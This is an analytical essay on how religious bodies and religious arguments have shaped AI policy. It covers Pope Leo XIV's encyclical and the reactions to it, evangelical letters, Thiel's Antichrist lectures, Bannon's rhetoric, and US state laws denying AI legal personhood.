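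## Religious bodies and religious arguments in AI policy

Religious opposition helped keep American officials away from embryo research for most of the 1980s. With AI, religion has mostly had the opposite effect. Churches and religious campaigners have asked governments to pay more attention to AI, including to the danger that people might lose control of it.

Some governments wanted to hear from religious bodies. In June 2024, Pope Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7 countries at Italy's invitation, the first time a pope had addressed their summit. He asked them to ban autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

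### Magnifica Humanitas

On May 25, 2026, Leo XIV, Francis's successor and the first American pope, released his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. The letter, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is mainly about AI. According to PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026), Leo called for strong rules and asked developers to work for the common good instead of profit. Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, quotes his request that lawmakers create "adequate regulatory tools" to uphold justice and limit the distorting effects of technological power. Leo also wanted AI development to slow down.

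The Church treats AI differently from embryo research. Catholic teaching holds that destroying an embryo is wrong in itself, so no safeguard could have made the research acceptable. Pope Leo called AI a "valuable tool" that needs watching. A Catholic legislator can therefore hold a hearing on how to test AI models without seeming to consider something the Church forbids.

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, praised the encyclical the day after its release. He told NBC News that it sounded "very profound" and that the Church was best placed to provide moral leadership on AI, as The Straits Times' *US V-P Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’* reported. Fifteen months earlier, in Paris, he had dismissed hand-wringing about safety. He had read only summaries and excerpts of the encyclical, according to Guldogan (2026), in *US vice president praises Pope Leo’s AI warnings*,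 and his reported remarks did not endorse any particular rule.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was less respectful. When a Fox host asked why the pope was commenting on AI, he said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of the pope's job. He was happy to discuss AI himself, though, and turned to electricity prices (Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for ‘Editorializing’ About AI*).

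Catholic organizations took the encyclical to Congress. Three theologians spoke about it at a Capitol briefing on June 17, according to Boston College's *Congressional briefing on ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*. The Jesuit magazine America described a letter in which the Jesuit Conference turned Leo's ideas into policy suggestions on inequality, defense, child protection and workers' rights. The conference planned to meet with members of Congress and their staff afterward. Catholic bishops had already written to Congress about AI in June 2025, when the chairmen of six of their committees sent a letter to the leaders of both parties, according to the Catholic newspaper The Tablet.

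It is harder to show that any of this changed policy. Catholic policy experts told Flores that the encyclical was coming up in discussions of online child safety and labor rules in Congress and state legislatures. They may be right, but they would be more likely than most people to notice such mentions. Elham Tabassi, who directs the Brookings Institution's work on AI, told National Catholic Reporter that she did not expect the encyclical to drive legislation, though it might influence important conversations.

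*Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter by an admirer of the pope, credits the encyclical with influencing the US administration. It notes that within days of the release, Vance quoted the encyclical to Air Force cadets and Trump signed an AI order he had previously shelved. But the order was largely about cyber defense, and Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed security officials that spring, so Mythos explains the order better than the encyclical does.

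European officials also welcomed the encyclical without changing course. *EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules* (Camara, 2026) reports that officials in Brussels said the encyclical echoed values already in Europe's technology laws. At the time, the European Parliament was moving to ease parts of the AI Act.

### The pope and the "hoax"

Most of the official response concerned familiar subjects such as children, work and war. But on September 28, two weeks after Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, reporters on the papal plane asked Leo what governments, especially those of the United States and China, should do to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. "We can’t just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he answered, according to an Associated Press report published by La Nación, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety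 concerns not 'fake news'*. He said he was not panicking and slept at night, but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news".

Leo came close to explicitly objecting to official silence. But his support could make the subject more awkward for Republicans. He and Trump had already quarreled over the war in Iran and over immigration, and *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims* (Lotz, 2026) presented Leo's remarks as a reply to the president. A Republican who repeated them might seem to be taking the pope's side in a wider dispute. Trump signed his accord with six AI companies the next day, but they had almost certainly begun negotiating it earlier.

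Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had organized the writing of the administration's 2025 AI plan, criticized the encyclical on religious grounds. *The Grand Humbling*, an article in the newsletter Letters from Leo, quotes him at length. Ball thinks people are building machines that will surpass them at the kinds of thinking they value most, which he calls "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". He thinks Pope Leo denies this by saying that AI cannot "really" do one thing or another. Ball wanted the Church to explain what remains unique about people, and thought it had instead become an awkward advocate of European-style regulation. *The Grand Humbling* replies that Leo spends most of the encyclical's 42,000 words on the questions Ball raises.

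Ball's objection suggests that religious teaching could reduce official attention to advanced AI without making anyone afraid to discuss it. Officials who believe that only people can truly think may conclude that a superhuman AI is impossible. That doesn't follow, because a program can break into a company's network whether or not it understands what it is doing. Leo doesn't seem to have reached that conclusion, since he took the warnings about rogue AI seriously.

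### American Protestants

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, addressed AI well before Leo became pope. In 2019 its policy office published a statement of principles that dozens of evangelical leaders signed. They welcomed AI as a product of human creativity but denied that technology should ever have human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency. In June 2023 the denomination passed a resolution asking leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with great care.

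In May 2025 two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote him an open letter. They supported rapid development of AI tools that could cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Their concern was specifically advanced AI, which most official statements of the time left out.

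The letter had no obvious effect. The White House plan that July included research on controlling AI, but officials had technical reasons to include it, and nothing connects that decision to the letter.

Religious leaders may still be useful to people who want officials to discuss advanced AI, because listeners are less likely to suspect them of the bias that Morris describes. Republicans who suspect that a computer scientist belongs to effective altruism are unlikely to suspect the same of a Southern Baptist pastor. Organizers seem to understand this. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has a program for working with religious communities. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Signatories included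 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised the Vatican on AI, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

The advantage may not last, because opponents can ask who recruited the pastors. If religious leaders speak mostly at events that AI safety organizations pay for, listeners may begin to suspect them of the same bias as those organizations.

### Opinion surveys

Religious leaders' views may differ from those of their members. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about AI. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 73 percent said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Fewer objected to its use in forecasting the weather or searching for new medicines.

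The question about faith involves something like Tetlock's sacred values, because many people don't want a machine in that part of life however well it performs. But the answers are weak evidence of whether religious people want governments to restrain advanced AI. Some devout people may think religious advice belongs to clergy but not object to a powerful AI that designs drugs. Some atheists probably chose the same answer because they see no use for religious advice from anyone.

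Religion could still matter politically if believers and nonbelievers took opposite sides, as they often do over abortion, and parties took up the dispute. So far, AI has not clearly divided people that way. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* observes that the Vatican and the atheist "rationalists" of Silicon Valley worry about the same thing. Ball made a religious case against the encyclical.

### Demons on the populist right

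Shortly after a conservative conference in December 2025, Bannon told Blaze Media that AI was the most important event in the history of the species, and "you can't get anybody to talk about it". He also said, "We are summoning the demon in a very primal way." Elon Musk had told an audience at MIT in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

The article, written by a co-founder of an AI company, describes a "spiritual theater" of the conflict over AI, where people argue about whether a superintelligence would be a god or an antichrist, whether today's chatbots are helpful assistants or demonic influences, and which cultural values they should have. But when Bannon explained the stakes, he asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country, which is a populist argument that makes equal sense without any religious claims.

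There is little sign that talk of demons has made AI harder for officials to discuss, although it could. A legislator who asks for a hearing on loss of control may not want to sound as if he thinks AI is demonic. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (September 2026), which makes a secular case for restraint, reports that Bannon headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist. It also lists Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the right's skeptics of AI.

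Among officials, Hawley has come closest to bringing religious conservatism into AI policy. In September 2025 he told a conservative conference that the country's founding ideals were incompatible with transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. His objections to AI led him to seek more government study of it. Later that month, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to submit advanced AI systems to a federal testing program, which would look for dangers including loss of control.

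### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, uses Christian ideas to argue against restraining technology. In September and October 2025, he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, will oppose Christ before the end of the world. Journalists obtained recordings of the lectures.

1. Nuclear weapons, AI and other technologies could destroy humanity, and people are right to take these dangers seriously.
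2. Frightened people will accept a world government that promises to protect them by controlling technology.
3. Such a government would be a tyranny with no outside power to resist it, and would also end scientific progress.
4. This matches the biblical warning about people who promise "peace and safety" just before disaster.

Thiel concluded that the modern Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

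Thiel's argument about world government is serious even without the theology. A worldwide ban on some kinds of AI research would need inspectors, and a government strong enough to enforce it everywhere might abuse its power. Bostrom himself argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, preventing it might require extensive surveillance and much stronger global governance. But most proposals before legislators are far more modest. An American agency that tests models before release would have far less power than a world government, and Thiel gives no reason to think that one must lead to the other.

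If officials took up Thiel's argument, it could do more to silence discussion than Bannon's talk of demons. Associating warnings with the Antichrist gives listeners a reason to distrust anyone who warns about AI, however good the evidence. Someone who calls AI demonic still wants the government to look into it.

No official is known to have repeated the argument in public. The American Conservative reports that Trump blamed warnings about AI on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", but this is ordinary political abuse. His officials usually cited China and innovation as their reasons. Vance would have been an obvious person to adopt the argument, since Thiel once employed him and gave about $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Thiel reportedly said in the lectures that he worried Vance was too close to the pope. The following spring, Vance praised the pope's encyclical on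 AI.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have decided in advance that an AI system cannot be a legal person. A legal person, such as a human or a company, can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

| State | Wording | Sponsor's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 law | AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" | Campaigns for the rights of nature |
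| Utah, 2024 law | No government body may "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, bodies of water, plants, animals and other nonhuman things | Proposals to give the Great Salt Lake legal rights |
| Ohio, 2025 bill | AI systems are "nonsentient entities" and cannot be legal persons, marry, own property or manage companies | Keeping people responsible for what AI does |

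The Idaho and Utah laws were therefore mainly about rivers and lakes, though they also covered AI. The sponsor of the Ohio bill, Republican Thaddeus Claggett, wanted to stop AI systems from taking on human legal roles, such as holding power of attorney. The bill's marriage clause got most of the attention, but other clauses matter more, including one that would prevent the owner or developer of an AI system from avoiding liability for harm by blaming the system.

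The sponsors' best-known arguments were secular. Still, the distinction these laws make between people and everything else agrees with the Southern Baptist statement of 2019, and some legislators may have supported it for religious reasons they didn't mention, as may have happened in the Spanish debate on same-sex marriage. But many secular people also think that a chatbot should not own property.

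Neither the Idaho nor the Utah law prevents officials from studying AI. Both settle whether AI can be a legal person, and a later legislature could change that. Utah set up a state office for AI policy in the same year it passed its personhood law, so the subject was not off-limits there.

Ohio's bill goes further because it declares as fact that AI systems are not sentient, meaning that they cannot feel anything. Most specialists probably think this is true of present systems, but there is no agreed test, and the answer could change as the systems do. Scientists at a state university could still study the question under the bill as introduced, but a state agency convinced by their evidence of sentience would have to treat AI as nonsentient until the legislature changed the law. This makes the bill more like North Carolina's law on rising seas than like the laws in Idaho and Utah. The bill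 might also discourage agencies from requesting such research, since they couldn't act on it.

### Other religions and states ruled by clergy

Jewish and Muslim authorities have mostly considered how AI affects religious practice. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on autonomous machines. He considered, among other things, whether Jews are responsible when their machines break religious law, and whether a robot could count toward the ten adults needed for communal prayer. In 2023 clerics of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organization, decided that Muslims should not rely on AI for religious rulings because nobody could guarantee that its answers were correct. These opinions limit what a machine may do in place of a rabbi or mufti, but they do not restrict governments from studying AI.

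Religious bodies have also cooperated on AI policy. In 2020 the Vatican's academy for bioethics drew up the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles such as transparency and accountability. Microsoft, IBM and the Italian government were among the first to sign, and Jewish and Muslim representatives joined in 2023.

No government is known to have refused to discuss advanced AI on religious grounds. Even states where clergy hold power have taken an interest in it. Vatican City issued a decree on AI that took effect in January 2025. The decree prohibits certain uses, such as those that discriminate against or manipulate people, and sets up a commission to supervise the rest.

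Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, told the cabinet in August 2024 that the country had to master AI instead of just using other people's. He predicted that powerful states would create an international AI agency, like the one for nuclear energy, and make other countries ask its permission. Thiel also fears international control of technology.

The Taliban government in Afghanistan may come closest to refusing AI on religious grounds. In September 2025 it cut off fiber-optic internet in several provinces, and a provincial spokesman said the purpose was to prevent immorality. The shutdown would also have made AI services harder to use, but the order was about the internet in general.

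Under Bénabou and colleagues' model, religious governments might have a reason to block AI if it weakened belief. *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (Jackson and colleagues, 2023) found that religiosity had fallen faster in countries and American metropolitan areas with more industrial robots. Places with more robots also differ in other ways, so the robots may not be the cause. If they are the cause, Iran's interest in AI would suggest that its rulers thought the economic and military benefits outweighed the harm to belief. They may also have expected to avoid much of that harm by controlling what Iranian AI systems could say about religion.
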